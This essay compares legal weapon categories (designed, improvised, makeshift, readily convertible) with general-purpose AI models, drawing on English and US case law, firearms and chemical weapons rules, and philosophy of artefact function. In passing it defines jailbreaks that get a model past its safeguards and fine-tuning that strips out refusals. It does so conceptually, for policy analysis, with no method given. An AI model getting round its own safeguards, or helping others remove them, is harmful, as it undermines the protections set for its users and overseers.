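# Designed or repurposed hazards: does the distinction between weapons, improvised weapons and makeshift weapons fit general-purpose AI models?

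## What separates a weapon, an improvised weapon and a makeshift weapon, and which AI terms are matched to them?

Objects that people use to injure one another fall into three rough classes. A designed weapon, such as a sword, is made to cause injury or damage. An improvised weapon is an ordinary object that someone uses to cause harm without altering it, such as a hammer swung at a person. A makeshift weapon is an ordinary object that someone has physically altered so that it harms more effectively. The usual example is a baseball bat with a nail driven through it.

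General-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task rather than just one, present a similar sorting problem. People call them dual use because they can be used for both benefit and harm. The same model can find a flaw in a program for an engineer who wants to repair it and for an intruder who wants to exploit it. Some of a model's harmful abilities may be present when the developer releases it, while others may appear only after someone trains it further, gets past its restrictions or connects it to other software. The weapon terms might help sort these cases, but people use several of the weapon and AI terms in more than one way.

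### The three classes of object

Whether an object counts as a weapon, an improvised weapon or a makeshift weapon depends mostly on what its maker intended and whether anyone has altered it since, and otherwise on its use. A sword on a wall is a designed weapon even if nobody has touched it for a century, and a bat with a nail through it is plausibly a makeshift weapon before anyone swings it. A hammer becomes an improvised weapon only when somebody uses it as one or intends to, and it stops being one when it goes back in the toolbox. English criminal law makes nearly the same distinction between articles made, adapted or merely intended for causing injury.

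Some evidence suggests that people perceive part of this division without legal training. In *Improper weapons are a neglected category of harmful objects*, Frugarello, Rusconi and Job (2022) asked 300 people online about "proper" weapons, "improper" weapons and everyday objects. Respondents judged the three groups differently on how dangerous they were, how often harmful events would occur and how controllable the hazard was. However, the "improper" group includes both objects that someone has adapted, such as the bat with the nail, and objects that someone merely carries with intent to injure, such as the hammer. The survey therefore supports a distinction between designed weapons and the rest, but it did not test the distinction between improvised and makeshift weapons.

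In everyday speech, "improvised weapon" often means an unaltered object. *You're Never Really Safe*, a paper on how British mothers and young women perceive the risk of sexual violence, uses the phrase for house keys held between the fingers and for a pencil. Explosives specialists use "improvised" differently. The *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide*, from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), defines an improvised explosive device as one "placed or fabricated in an improvised manner", normally from non-military components. *Improvised Explosive Device (IED)*, an entry in a lexicon hosted by the US standards institute NIST, gives a forensic definition in which the parts were never designed or produced to go together but can explode when combined. Because somebody has to build such a device, it is a makeshift weapon under the definitions above, even though it is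 called "improvised".

Calling an explosive device makeshift stretches the term a little. The bat is a single object that has been altered, whereas an explosive device may consist of parts that are each unaltered and harmless alone. If the device counts as makeshift, then assembling things counts as altering them. This will matter for AI models that somebody has connected to tools.

Arms-control usage is wider still. *Do not try this at home!* (2025), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), sorts improvisation into two categories. The first is converting non-lethal items, such as blank-firing pistols or commercial drones, into lethal ones. The second is making weapons from scratch, from crude single-shot guns to fully 3D-printed firearms. A converted pistol is a makeshift weapon in this report's sense. A printed firearm is a designed weapon, even if it is made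 in a home workshop, because its maker meant it to injure from the start. An unaltered hammer fits neither of UNIDIR's categories.

According to UNIDIR, converted firearms make up about 40% of annual firearm seizures in the Netherlands. An object is called readily convertible if nobody has altered it yet but someone could turn it into a working weapon with little time, skill or equipment. UNIDIR's *Facilitating cooperation to counter improvised weapon production* (2025) recommends using existing rules on readily convertible blank-firing guns as a template for other items.

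### How developers make a model, and how others change it

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by a very large number of connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. The weights are the closest counterpart to the material of a physical object, so it is useful to check whether each step in a model's life changes them.

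*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts backed by over 30 countries and international organisations, describes the usual order of steps in developing a model. Developers first collect and clean the data. There are no trained weights at this point, but developers can influence what the model will later know by removing examples that contain dangerous knowledge.

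The first stage of training, called pre-training, comes next. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an immense body of text, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pre-training changes all the model's weights and produces the base model. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models for reasoning, uses the term only for models that have had no further training after this stage.

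A base model continues text, and it can be nearly useless as an assistant. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, a 2026 paper, compares the base and instruction-trained versions of Qwen3-1.7B, a small Chinese open model. The paper reports that the base version produces gibberish when prompts arrive in chat format, because it cannot parse the markers that separate the turns of a conversation, but does better with plain prompts. On questions inviting introspection, the word "experience" appeared in 15% of the base version's answers and 35% of the instruction-trained version's, while "philosophy" appeared in under 9% and 34%, respectively. The two versions were given different prompt formats, so these figures are only a rough guide to the effect of the later training.

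Developers next train the model to follow some instructions and refuse others, which they call post-training. *Position* explains that in instruction-tuning the model still learns to predict the next token, but it learns from pairs of an instruction and a good response, and only errors on the response count. In preference-tuning, each example contains a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Reinforcement learning rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. These methods all change the model's weights, and developers use them to make the model more helpful and safer, for instance by training it to decline requests for help with weapons.

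*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually full training figures for one model family from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The larger model, which has 32 billion weights, took about 47 days for the base stages and about 9 days for post-training on 1,024 high-end chips. At two dollars per chip-hour, the whole run would cost about $2.75 million.

Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use of a model. Trained refusals are in the model's weights, while separate classifiers that block requests or answers, and rules about who may have access, are outside them. Bengio and colleagues therefore distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with an interface, filters and web access. The released model is the model as its developer ships it, with later training and safeguards in place. Release does not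 change the weights, but it determines who can change them next, because anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, while users of a closed model send requests to the developer's servers.

After release, three kinds of intervention matter most here.

- A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards. The weights do not change, and the next user meets the same model as before.
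- Fine-tuning is further training, usually on far less data than the first training used. The weights change. Developers fine-tune during post-training, and outsiders can do it to any open-weight model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of models shared online, counts a model as derived from another if it takes over the other's weights and then undergoes more training, merging with a further model, or quantization (storing the weights at lower precision). Copying only the architecture does not count.
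- Scaffolding is software around a model that gives it tools, memory or a way to work in many steps. A calculator is a simple case. The weights stay as they were, though the combined system may do things the model could not do alone.

### The candidate match

Set side by side, the two vocabularies suggest the following pairs.

| Class of object | Example | Candidate AI counterpart | What has changed |
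|---|---|---|---|
| Designed weapon | Sword | Model built for a harmful purpose | Nothing since it was made; harm was the aim of the training |
| Improvised weapon | Unaltered hammer | Jailbroken model | The input; the weights stay the same |
| Makeshift weapon | Bat with a nail through it | Fine-tuned or tool-equipped model | The weights (fine-tuning) or the surrounding software (tools) |

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) offers the closest published parallel. It criticizes American policy that measures danger by the computing power behind a model. It argues that no model is a weapon by virtue of its architecture or training compute, but that a model can become one through "intentional development, modification, or deployment". These three processes match the table rather well. Development would yield a designed weapon, and one of the paper's examples is a dataset created to train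 a detector for radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. Modification would yield a makeshift weapon, and deployment an improvised one.

Gupta and Reddie do not treat the three routes as separate classes, however, and part of their definition does not follow the table's divisions. They count a system as weaponized if it has the "objective immediate capability" to cause serious harm, whatever its developer intended, or if it could cause such harm after a minor modification. They exclude a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining before it could identify military targets. This test resembles "readily convertible" and emphasizes how close a system is to causing harm, while the table emphasizes the object's history.

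One difficulty with the table is that we can't say somebody has altered a thing without knowing what the unaltered thing was. The unaltered bat is easy to identify. For a model, the natural answer is "the base model", but people use that phrase loosely. Bengio and colleagues define the base model as the product of pre-training, but later describe model release as making "the base model" accessible to others. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, the label is relative. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* instructs uploaders to enter whichever model they started from as the "base model", and its own example, zephyr-7b-beta, is an already fine-tuned chat model. Research tables also use the label this way. *Witness Overlap* (2026), a study of how models in a family descend from one another, lists versions with "Instruct" in their names as the base of their families.

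The strict sense of "base model" is not firm either. Many developers now insert a stage called midtraining between pre-training and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and that the data often include examples in instruction format. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in Olmo 3's 100 billion tokens of midtraining, and they call the resulting model "base". *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) instead describes midtraining as an addition to a finished base model. The stage is substantial under either description. In the 2026 paper, 500 billion tokens of midtraining raised one model's scores by 3.8, 7.0 and 3.5 points on three versions of a software repair test, with identical fine-tuning afterwards. A reader also cannot assume that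 a recent base model learned only from human writing, because, as *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) points out, nobody can rule out training on the outputs of other language models.

The loose usage matters because the released model has itself been altered, partly to make it safer. In the hammer comparison, the object the user picks up has therefore already been modified. None of the three classes covers an ordinary object changed so that it harms less easily. The nearest physical case is the reactivation of downgraded firearms, which UNIDIR lists among its conversions, but a downgraded firearm began as a designed weapon and a base model did not. If the released model is the starting point, a jailbroken model is an unaltered object in harmful use, and fine-tuning away its refusals is an alteration. If the starting point is the base model in the strict sense,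 the released model is already altered, and removing its refusals looks more like partial restoration. The public often cannot obtain that base model. The Allen Institute publishes Olmo 3 at every stage, but Qwen 3 32B, a comparable Chinese model, has no released base model, as Ettinger and colleagues observe.

Another reason to settle the starting point is that altering a model may not add to what it can do. Driving a nail through a bat both alters the bat and adds to what it can do. A change to a model's weights might add an ability, or it might expose a latent capability, one the model already had but did not show in ordinary use. Researchers look for latent capabilities by elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance on a task. They gauge the danger by uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's chance of causing harm beyond what other available means allow.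 The question is whether knowing what someone altered, if anything, is enough to tell which harmful capabilities a general-purpose model already had and which ones came from fine-tuning, a jailbreak or a set of tools.

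## How does weapons law treat objects that are made, altered or merely used to harm?

Courts have long had to decide whether an object is a weapon. They may consider why it was made, whether someone has physically altered it, what the person holding it intends, or how easily someone could convert it into a working weapon. These four tests can lead to different conclusions about the same object. A British statute of 1953 contains the first three. The fourth comes mainly from firearms law, and the US Supreme Court examined it at length in 2025.

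### Made, adapted or intended

The UK Prevention of Crime Act 1953 makes it an offence to have an offensive weapon in a public place without lawful authority or reasonable excuse. Section 1(4) covers "any article made or adapted for use for causing injury to the person", and any article the carrier intends to use that way. Parliament reused the words "made or adapted" in 2026 for offences that concern AI. In *R v Simpson* (1983), the Court of Appeal found three categories in the 1953 definition. *Offensive weapons*, a criminal law textbook chapter by Ormerod and Laird (2021), gives examples of each. Daggers, bayonets and knuckledusters are made for causing injury, while a bottle broken for that purpose and a chair leg studded with nails are adapted for it. Any article can fall into the third category if the person carrying it intends to injure someone with it, and courts have included a cricket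 bat, a stone, a pickaxe handle and a drum of pepper.

To decide whether an article is "made for" causing injury, a jury considers what that kind of article is generally made for. The owner's plans do not matter at this stage. In *Garry v CPS* (2019), a plumber said that his butterfly knife was his preferred tool for cutting aluminium. That was relevant to whether he had a reasonable excuse for carrying the knife, but the knife was still a weapon. A harmless second function does not change the classification either. In a 2011 case, the defence argued that a flick knife which was also a lighter fell outside the category, but the Court of Appeal rejected the argument because the lighter did not make the knife less dangerous.

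It is less clear whether frequent misuse can show what an object was made for. One court accepted that the use of rice flails as weapons was enough evidence that people make them for that purpose. Ormerod and Laird call this doubtful, and they seem right, because the same reasoning would make kitchen knives designed weapons.

The decisions on alteration are hard to reconcile, although it looks like the easiest test to apply because a court can examine the object. In 1997 the High Court held that removing the head of a pickaxe did not make the handle an adapted weapon. In 2006 it thought that unscrewing a pool cue, so that the butt end could be used for violence, might amount to adapting it. Ormerod and Laird think this goes too far. Both cases involve changing an object only by removing part of it, which makes them a useful comparison for the removal of a model's refusals.

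It is also uncertain whether the person who altered the object must have meant harm. Ormerod and Laird argue that if a milk bottle breaks by accident, nobody has "adapted" it, even though it is now much better suited to injuring people. In their view, it becomes an offensive weapon only if somebody then carries it with intent to injure. They would also require the adaptor to have intended injury to another person. A Crown Court took the opposite view in the 1970s, when it held that a man who broke a bottle to kill himself had an adapted weapon. If Ormerod and Laird are right, the alteration test includes an intention test, but the intention that matters is that of whoever altered the object, who may not be the person now holding it. Someone who accidentally weakens a model's refusals while fine-tuning it for an innocent purpose would be in much the same position as someone who accidentally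 breaks a bottle.

The category determines what each side has to prove. If an article is made or adapted for injury, the prosecution needs to prove only that the defendant had it in a public place. The defendant must then show lawful authority or a reasonable excuse on the balance of probabilities. If the article is ordinary, the prosecution must prove that the defendant carried it with intent to injure. Ormerod and Laird add that a conviction should not stand if some jurors think the article was adapted and others think it was merely intended for harm. The jury therefore has to agree on one category, even though an object might satisfy two.

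The person must intend to injure someone with the article. Recklessness about injury is not enough, and neither, except in very unusual cases, is an intention to frighten. A conditional intention is enough. Ormerod and Laird imagine a person who sets out from Berkshire with a domestic knife, intending to use it in Cornwall if the need arises. The knife is an offensive weapon for as long as the person has that intention and is carrying it in public. Once the person believes that the occasion for using it has passed, the knife stops being an offensive weapon, though it has not physically changed, and carrying it home may be no offence. Intending to use an article only in self-defence does not take it outside the definition, according to *Offensive Weapons, Knives, Bladed and Pointed Articles*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales.

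Parliament can also restrict an object without deciding whether it is a weapon. The CPS guidance describes a separate offence that covers any article with a blade or sharp point in a public place, except a folding pocketknife with a blade of three inches or less. Another offence covers any substance that can burn human skin by corrosion, which includes strong drain cleaner but not household bleach. The prosecution does not have to show what the maker or holder intended, although holders can defend themselves by showing a good reason, such as a plumber's need for drain cleaner at work. Because these rules depend on an object's physical features or effects, they show that a legislature can regulate a harmful capability directly if it is willing to make many innocent people account for what they carry.

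### The crutch and the hammer

The intention test has a limit that is important for improvised weapons. The Court of Appeal restated it on 1 September 2026 in *R v Kalinga* (Hickinbottom, 2026).

On 25 April 2025, Anthony Kalinga got into a fight in Bournemouth with an acquaintance who had two crutches. The acquaintance swung one at Kalinga, and a passer-by handed Kalinga the other, which had been lying on the ground. Security footage showed Kalinga hitting the man with it within a second or two and continuing to hit him after he fell. A jury convicted Kalinga of assault occasioning actual bodily harm and of having an offensive weapon, the crutch. He appealed only against the weapon conviction.

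Crutches aren't made to injure people, and this one hadn't been altered, so the charge depended entirely on Kalinga's intention. On a literal reading of section 1(4), the prosecution had a good case, because he had the crutch in his hand in a public street and evidently meant to hurt someone with it. But the same reading would cover anyone who deliberately hit someone with any object in public.

English judges took about twenty years to deal with the difference between carrying an object as a weapon and merely using it as one. In *R v Jura* (1954), a man at a shooting gallery lost his temper and shot a woman with the gallery's air rifle. The court quashed his weapon conviction because he had an obvious excuse for carrying the rifle, and only his use of it was unlawful. Other judges separated carrying from use less carefully. In *Woodward v Koessler* (1958), a boy had brought a sheath knife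 to force the door of a cinema and then threatened the elderly caretaker with it. One judge said that how a person used an article showed what he had it for. In *Harrison v Thornton* (1966), a man picked up a stone during a street dispute and threw it. The court held that the stone became an offensive weapon as soon as he armed himself with it.

*Ohlson v Hylton* (1975) settled that a person does not commit a weapons offence merely by using an object to attack someone. A carpenter got into an altercation at Blackfriars Underground station, took a hammer from his case and immediately hit a man on the head with it. Lord Widgery, the Lord Chief Justice, held that this was an assault but not a weapons offence. To convict under the 1953 Act, the prosecution must show that the defendant was already carrying or equipped with the weapon and intended to use it offensively "before any occasion for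 its actual use had arisen". Lord Widgery reasoned that the criminal law could already punish armed attacks, and that the Act was meant to stop people from carrying weapons before they attacked anyone. If seizing an object mid-fight counted as carrying it, every armed assault in a public place would automatically be a weapons offence too.

An intention to strike always comes at least a moment before the blow, so the rule cannot depend only on which came first. In a 2001 case about a girl who swung a dog lead at police officers, the High Court therefore treated the question as one of degree. A court considers how much time passed, what was happening, and whether taking up the article was part of the attack. In *R v Tucker* (2016), by contrast, the defendant's conviction stood because he already had a cricket bat and the intention to use it when he set out. He left a house, walked about 30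 metres to a fight already under way, and hit a man who was on the ground.

In Kalinga's case, Hickinbottom held that receiving the crutch and forming the intention could not be separated from the assault, and that the trial judge should have withdrawn the weapon charge from the jury. The Crown's barrister conceded as much, and the court added that the Crown should never have brought the charge. The court quashed the weapon conviction, and the prosecution did not seek a retrial. This made no practical difference to Kalinga, because his one-month sentence for the crutch ran alongside a fourteen-month sentence for the assault, which already reflected the use of the crutch as a weapon.

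Some prosecutors may find this hard to reconcile with their instructions. Under CPS guidance, they should charge possession separately "wherever possible" when someone has used a weapon in another offence, so that courts impose the minimum sentences for possession. They cannot bring a separate charge for an object that somebody grabs during a fight.

The crutch and the carpenter's hammer are both improvised weapons, yet neither man committed an offence under the 1953 Act, which covers improvised weapons only when someone carries them planning to use them as weapons. When an object is merely used to harm, the law of assault applies to the person who used it, and a court usually doesn't need to classify the object. This suggests that asking whether a thing is a weapon is mostly useful before any harm occurs, when the law has to decide who may make, sell or carry it.

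None of these cases places any duty on the manufacturer of the crutch or the hammer. The 1953 Act applies to the person carrying the object in public. A legal model for the duties of AI developers has to come from rules that apply to makers and sellers, where the test of ready conversion is more useful.

### Gun kits and ready conversion

The US Gun Control Act of 1968 requires businesses that make, import or deal in firearms to hold licences and keep sales records. They must usually also run background checks on buyers, and makers and importers must put serial numbers on their guns. The Act defines firearms to include any weapon that will fire a projectile using an explosive, is designed to, or "may readily be converted" to do so. This expressly includes starter guns, the blank-firing pistols used at races.

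Companies then began to sell kits of parts that buyers could finish into a gun at home, and some claimed that a kit was not a firearm. Police forces sent about 1,600 of the resulting untraceable guns for tracing in 2017 and over 19,000 in 2021. The federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) responded in 2022 with a rule that included kits in the definition of a firearm if they could be readily completed. Manufacturers and hobbyists sued, arguing that the Act could never cover a kit. The US Supreme Court rejected that argument by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025).

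Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, used the "Buy Build Shoot" kit as an example. It contained all the components of a semiautomatic pistol. In an ATF test, a person who had never seen the kit before built a gun from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and publicly available instructions. For the Act to apply, the kit had to be a weapon and had to be capable of firing, designed to fire or readily convertible into something that fires.

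To decide whether the kit was a weapon, the US Supreme Court majority considered how people use words for man-made things. Linguists call these words artifact nouns. People usually understand them by the thing's intended function, so they sometimes use them for unfinished things. An author may ask a friend to read her novel when she has only a draft, and a buyer will call a flat-pack table a table while it is still in the box. A rifle taken apart for cleaning is still a weapon. According to the Court, a kit whose purpose is equally obvious can be a weapon too.

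Because the majority read "weapon" as an instrument of combat, the ATF has no authority under this provision over industrial tools or toy guns, even if they "expel a projectile by the action of an explosive". Some construction nail guns do this without any conversion, but they fall outside the definition because they are not meant for combat. Ready conversion is therefore not enough under the American statute. A court must first find that the object is a weapon, based on its intended function.

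That requirement would make the Act's approach awkward to apply to a general-purpose model, which seems more like the industrial tool than the pistol kit. Gupta and Reddie's definition of a weaponized AI system avoids the problem because it depends only on how close the system is to causing serious harm, not on the developer's intention. It keeps the American test's concern with conversion but drops its protection for industrial tools. Firearms law doesn't justify that change, though there may be other good reasons to make it for AI.

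Whether a kit "may readily be converted" under the ATF's rule depends on factors including the time, expertise, equipment and expense involved, the ease, scope and feasibility of the work, and the availability of the other necessary parts. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) explains that the rule defines "readily" as fairly or reasonably efficient, quick and easy, though the process need not be the quickest or easiest available.

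The majority compared the kit with the starter gun rather than going through these factors one by one. A starter gun normally has a deliberately blocked barrel, so it cannot fire bullets and was not designed to. Since Congress still counted it as a firearm, the only remaining explanation is that someone can readily convert it. An earlier court had found that a person with no specialised knowledge could do so in less than an hour with an ordinary power tool. The Buy Build Shoot kit required no more time, effort, expertise or equipment than that, so it also counted as readily convertible.

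The part of the judgment about the blocked barrel is probably the most relevant to AI. The starter gun's maker blocked the barrel as a physical safeguard against harmful use, but Congress regulated the product anyway because the safeguard was easy to undo.

Gorsuch accepted that this reasoning has limits. Some kits will be so incomplete, or so difficult to finish, that nobody could fairly call them weapons, just as nobody would call a few lines of prose a novel or a pile of logs a table. The ATF's own rule excludes raw material such as an unformed block of metal. The majority did not say where the line falls. The challengers had argued that no kit could ever qualify, so one qualifying kit was enough to defeat their argument.

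Justice Thomas dissented. He thought that an unfinished kit is no more "something to fight with" than a block of metal. In his view, Congress had written the starter gun into the Act as an exception, and courts could not add others. He also feared that the majority's reasoning would extend to the AR-15, a popular rifle that can be converted into a machine gun. Millions of AR-15 owners might then already have machine guns, which federal law treats far more strictly than ordinary rifles. The majority replied that machine guns fall under a different statute with different wording, and noted that the government did not claim that AR-15 parts qualified.

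Thomas also objected to a provision of the rule that lets the ATF consider the tools, instructions and marketing materials supplied with an unfinished part. He reproduced pictures of two unfinished parts that lacked the same key machining. Under the rule, only the one that came with tools for completing it was a firearm. Thomas thought that nothing outside an object could change what the object was. The majority did not decide this question, which will come up again with AI models that depend on outside tools.

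Justice Alito dissented separately, mostly on procedural grounds, although the Congressional Research Service's summary lists him as joining Justice Thomas's dissent. He doubted that the challengers should have to show that the rule was invalid in every application, and he thought it unfair to treat them as having agreed to that standard. He agreed with the majority about the kit itself. Eight of the nine justices therefore accepted that the Act could cover a kit as complete as this one, and the main disagreement was over less complete products.

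Justice Kavanaugh, who joined the majority in the 2025 case, warned that the line was "not entirely clear" and that a business acting in good faith might struggle to find it. In August 2026 Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, held that the rule's definitions were unconstitutionally vague. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) reports O'Connor's finding that the ATF's eight factors do not establish when a piece of metal or plastic becomes a firearm, leave people guessing, and give the agency too much discretion. O'Connor also held that the restrictions violate the constitutional right to bear arms. The Supreme Court had considered neither objection, because that case concerned only whether the Act gave the ATF the authority to make the rule.

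The ruling protects only one company, Defense Distributed, and a gun-rights group and its members, and it covers only some of the company's products, according to Josh C's *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era 'Ghost Gun' Rule Unconstitutional*. The judge issued no nationwide injunction, according to All3DP's *What This Week's Texas Ruling Means for New York's 3D Printer Gun*, so the rule still applies to everyone else.

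Still, O'Connor's objection applies to more than guns. Time, skill and equipment are matters of degree, so if a law lists them without thresholds or weights, a seller cannot know in advance which products it covers. The Supreme Court could use the starter gun as a benchmark. A lawmaker who wanted to call some AI models readily convertible would need a similar benchmark or a numerical threshold.

### Blank-firing pistols and toxic chemicals

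Britain's Firearms Act 1982 has a shorter version of the conversion test. An imitation firearm is readily convertible if someone could turn it into a real one without special skill in making or adapting guns, and with only tools that people commonly use for building and maintenance at home. Unlike the American rule, this test does not mention time or expense.

In early 2025 the National Crime Agency and the police announced that blank-firing pistols from four Turkish brands met this test, and they gave owners until the end of February to hand them in. Adults had been able to buy these pistols from shops without a firearms licence. The owners had not altered them, and most presumably had no wish to injure anyone. The pistols were illegal because other people could convert pistols of the same kind. The authorities knew this only because they had tried converting them, so a maker or seller can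 discover long after a product has gone on sale that it was readily convertible.

Purpose matters most in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons. Its drafters faced a dual-use problem much like the one with AI, since many poisonous chemicals have ordinary industrial uses. Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. It treats all toxic chemicals, and the ingredients for making them, as chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for a purpose the treaty permits, such as industry, agriculture, medicine or research, and their types and quantities are consistent with that purpose.

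Specialists call this the general purpose criterion, a term unrelated to general-purpose AI models. Under it, a water company's chlorine is not a chemical weapon, but the same gas becomes one if an army acquires it to poison people. Chlorine is not on the treaty's lists of chemicals for declaration and inspection, but the definition applies whether or not a chemical is listed. It would cover a chemical that nobody has invented yet in the same way.

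The condition about types and quantities lets inspectors test a holder's claims. A laboratory may well need a few grams of a nerve agent to develop an antidote, but it could not justify holding several tonnes. English courts similarly infer a person's intention from the circumstances in which he carried a bat or a knife. Under the 1953 Act, however, the prosecutor has to prove that the holder of an ordinary object meant harm, whereas under the treaty a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its intended use is permitted.

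Article II also covers munitions and devices "specifically designed" to cause harm by releasing toxic chemicals. Their classification depends on the maker's purpose, so an empty shell designed for this use is a chemical weapon even if nobody ever fills it.

### Which test decides each class

The table shows which tests apply to each class of object. It divides improvised weapons in two because the 1953 Act covers them only when the person carrying the object formed the intention to injure before the occasion to use it arose.

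| Class of object | Deciding test | What has to be true | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed weapon | Maker's purpose | The object is of a kind made to injure, whatever its present owner does with it | Flick knife that is also a lighter |
| Makeshift weapon | Physical alteration | Somebody has altered the object to make it suitable for injuring people; whether that person must have meant harm is unsettled | Chair leg studded with nails |
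| Improvised weapon carried in advance | Holder's intention | The holder means to injure someone before any occasion for using the object arises | Cricket bat in *Tucker* |
| Improvised weapon seized during a fight | None of the four; the law of assault applies | Taking up the object is part of the attack | Hammer in *Ohlson*, crutch in *Kalinga* |
| Readily convertible object | Ease of conversion | Conversion takes little skill or equipment and, in American law, little time; the American statute also requires that the object already be a "weapon" | Pistol kit, starter gun |
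| Toxic chemical | Holder's intention, checked against type and quantity | The holder has no permitted purpose, or the type or amount does not fit the stated one | Chlorine acquired to poison people |

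## What is a general-purpose AI model designed for?

When an English jury decides whether a knife is an offensive weapon, it considers what knives of that kind are generally made for. This is fairly easy with a flick knife, which has a long history and few uses, but harder with a general-purpose AI model, which is newer and has a great many uses. Its developer trains it to predict text, then to help people, and sells access to programmers, biologists and almost any other paying customer. If the model can also help someone break into a computer network, that ability might be part of the model's purpose or a side effect. The answer depends on what gives an artefact its purpose, and philosophers disagree about that.

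### Where an artefact's purpose comes from

The most familiar view is that an artefact is for whatever its maker meant it to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, the philosopher Karen Neander holds a version of this view, on which a designer can give a thing a function just by believing or hoping that it will have a certain effect and selecting it for that purpose. A hammer therefore has its function as soon as someone designs it, without the long history of natural selection that gave birds' wings theirs.

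This view has trouble with improvised weapons. On the encyclopedia's reading, a woman who pounds in a nail with the heel of her shoe also gives the shoe a function, just by intending to use it that way. If so, a man who swings a hammer at somebody gives the hammer the function of injuring people, and it is hard to say how the hammer differs from a sword. To distinguish them, one would have to show that a maker's intention counts for more than a user's. English law is built on that assumption, since the owner's plans are irrelevant to what an article was "made for".

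For Ruth Millikan, an object's direct proper function is the effect that led people to keep reproducing earlier objects of its kind. People go on making can openers because earlier ones opened cans, so a can opener is for opening cans even if it is broken. A newly invented device has no predecessors, so Millikan allows it a derived proper function, which comes from the inventor's intention.

Beth Preston accepts the first half of this account but not the second. She adds that objects have system functions, which depend on the part they play in some larger arrangement. The proper function of plates is to hold food, but a plate under a potted plant works as a saucer, and a stack of plates can press the water out of tofu. This distinction matches the weapon vocabulary rather well, since injuring people is the proper function of a sword but only a system function of a hammer used in a fight.

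Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, also defends Millikan's approach and calls the appeal to makers' intentions "fatally flawed". She doesn't think an artefact's current uses or capacities can settle its function either. If she is right, causing harm is not a model's function merely because the model can cause harm or because some people now use it to do so.

A further account starts from the instructions that come with an artefact. Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, argue that functions depend on use plans. A use plan is a series of actions, including the handling of objects, that someone takes to reach a goal, such as filling a coffee pot and a filter to make fresh coffee. A person can justifiably treat some capacity of an object as its function, relative to a plan, under three conditions:

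- Intention: the person believes that the object has the capacity and that the plan works partly because of it.
- Causal role: the person can justify those beliefs, which requires some knowledge of what the object can physically do.
- Evolution: the person has passed the plan and the beliefs on to others, or has received them from someone else, along with testimony that the designer holds those beliefs.

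The last condition separates an artefact's function from the other things it can do. Car makers pass on a plan for using cars to travel, but not one for using them to make noise, so making noise is not a function of cars. Proper use follows a plan that has become socially established, usually because recognised designers devised it. A screwdriver is not a paint-tin opener, however often people use one to open paint tins. *Knowledge of artefact functions* also links the idea of "improper" use to designers, because they tell users how they ought to use a thing.

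### Predicting text and helping people

For a base model, the maker's intention and the history of training point to different purposes. Developers spend millions of dollars on training because they want abilities that they can turn into products, and predicting the next word is a way of getting them. The training process, however, rewards only prediction.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) examines what a model's task would be if its training history determined it. The paper uses the philosopher Nicholas Shea's view that a system's tasks are the outcomes that stabilised its behaviour in the past. For example, a frog snaps at small black flying things, but the habit survived because such things tended to be flies, so a frog that catches anything else has failed. In pre-training, success at predicting tokens stabilises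 a model's behaviour.

The paper illustrates the difference by supposing that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that few people have heard the news. A model that still names Warsaw has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write, because most people still write Warsaw, but it has failed if its task is to answer factual questions. The paper argues that training on human feedback gives a model tasks of the second kind, because reviewers choose between answers partly by what the answers mean. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) similarly argues that feedback training can give a model the causal history it needs for its internal states to refer to the world.

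This later training can take far less time than the base stages, as it did for Olmo 3. It may still give the model a new purpose, since time spent seems a poor guide to purpose. A smith may take much longer to make a bar of steel than to put an edge on it, and the same bar could have been made into a ploughshare instead.

If training history decides what a model is for, a base model is for predicting text, and a released model is for giving the kind of answers its trainers preferred, including refusals. A released model that explains how to hurt someone has therefore failed at its task, which makes it more like a faulty tool than a weapon. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) makes the related point, following Millikan, that a linguistic device gets its function from its reproductive history and keeps that function even when it fails to perform it.

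Models have a second kind of history, though, because developers build new ones when earlier ones succeed. Suppose customers pay for a model because it finds flaws in software, and the developer makes the next model for that reason. Finding flaws is then a proper function of the new model in Millikan's sense, even if nobody planned it for the old one. A side effect can become a purpose this way, and quickly when new models appear every few months.

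Use plans give a less definite answer. Houkes and Vermaas noticed that mobile phones play a part in many plans at once, or in none clearly. A general-purpose model is a more extreme case, because its developer more or less invites users to bring their own plans. The developer rules out some plans through usage rules and refusals, which makes harmful use improper. But the same words can belong to a permitted plan or a forbidden one. When OpenAI introduced a programme that gives defenders early access to its most capable models, it gave the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which might come from someone repairing a system or someone preparing to attack one.

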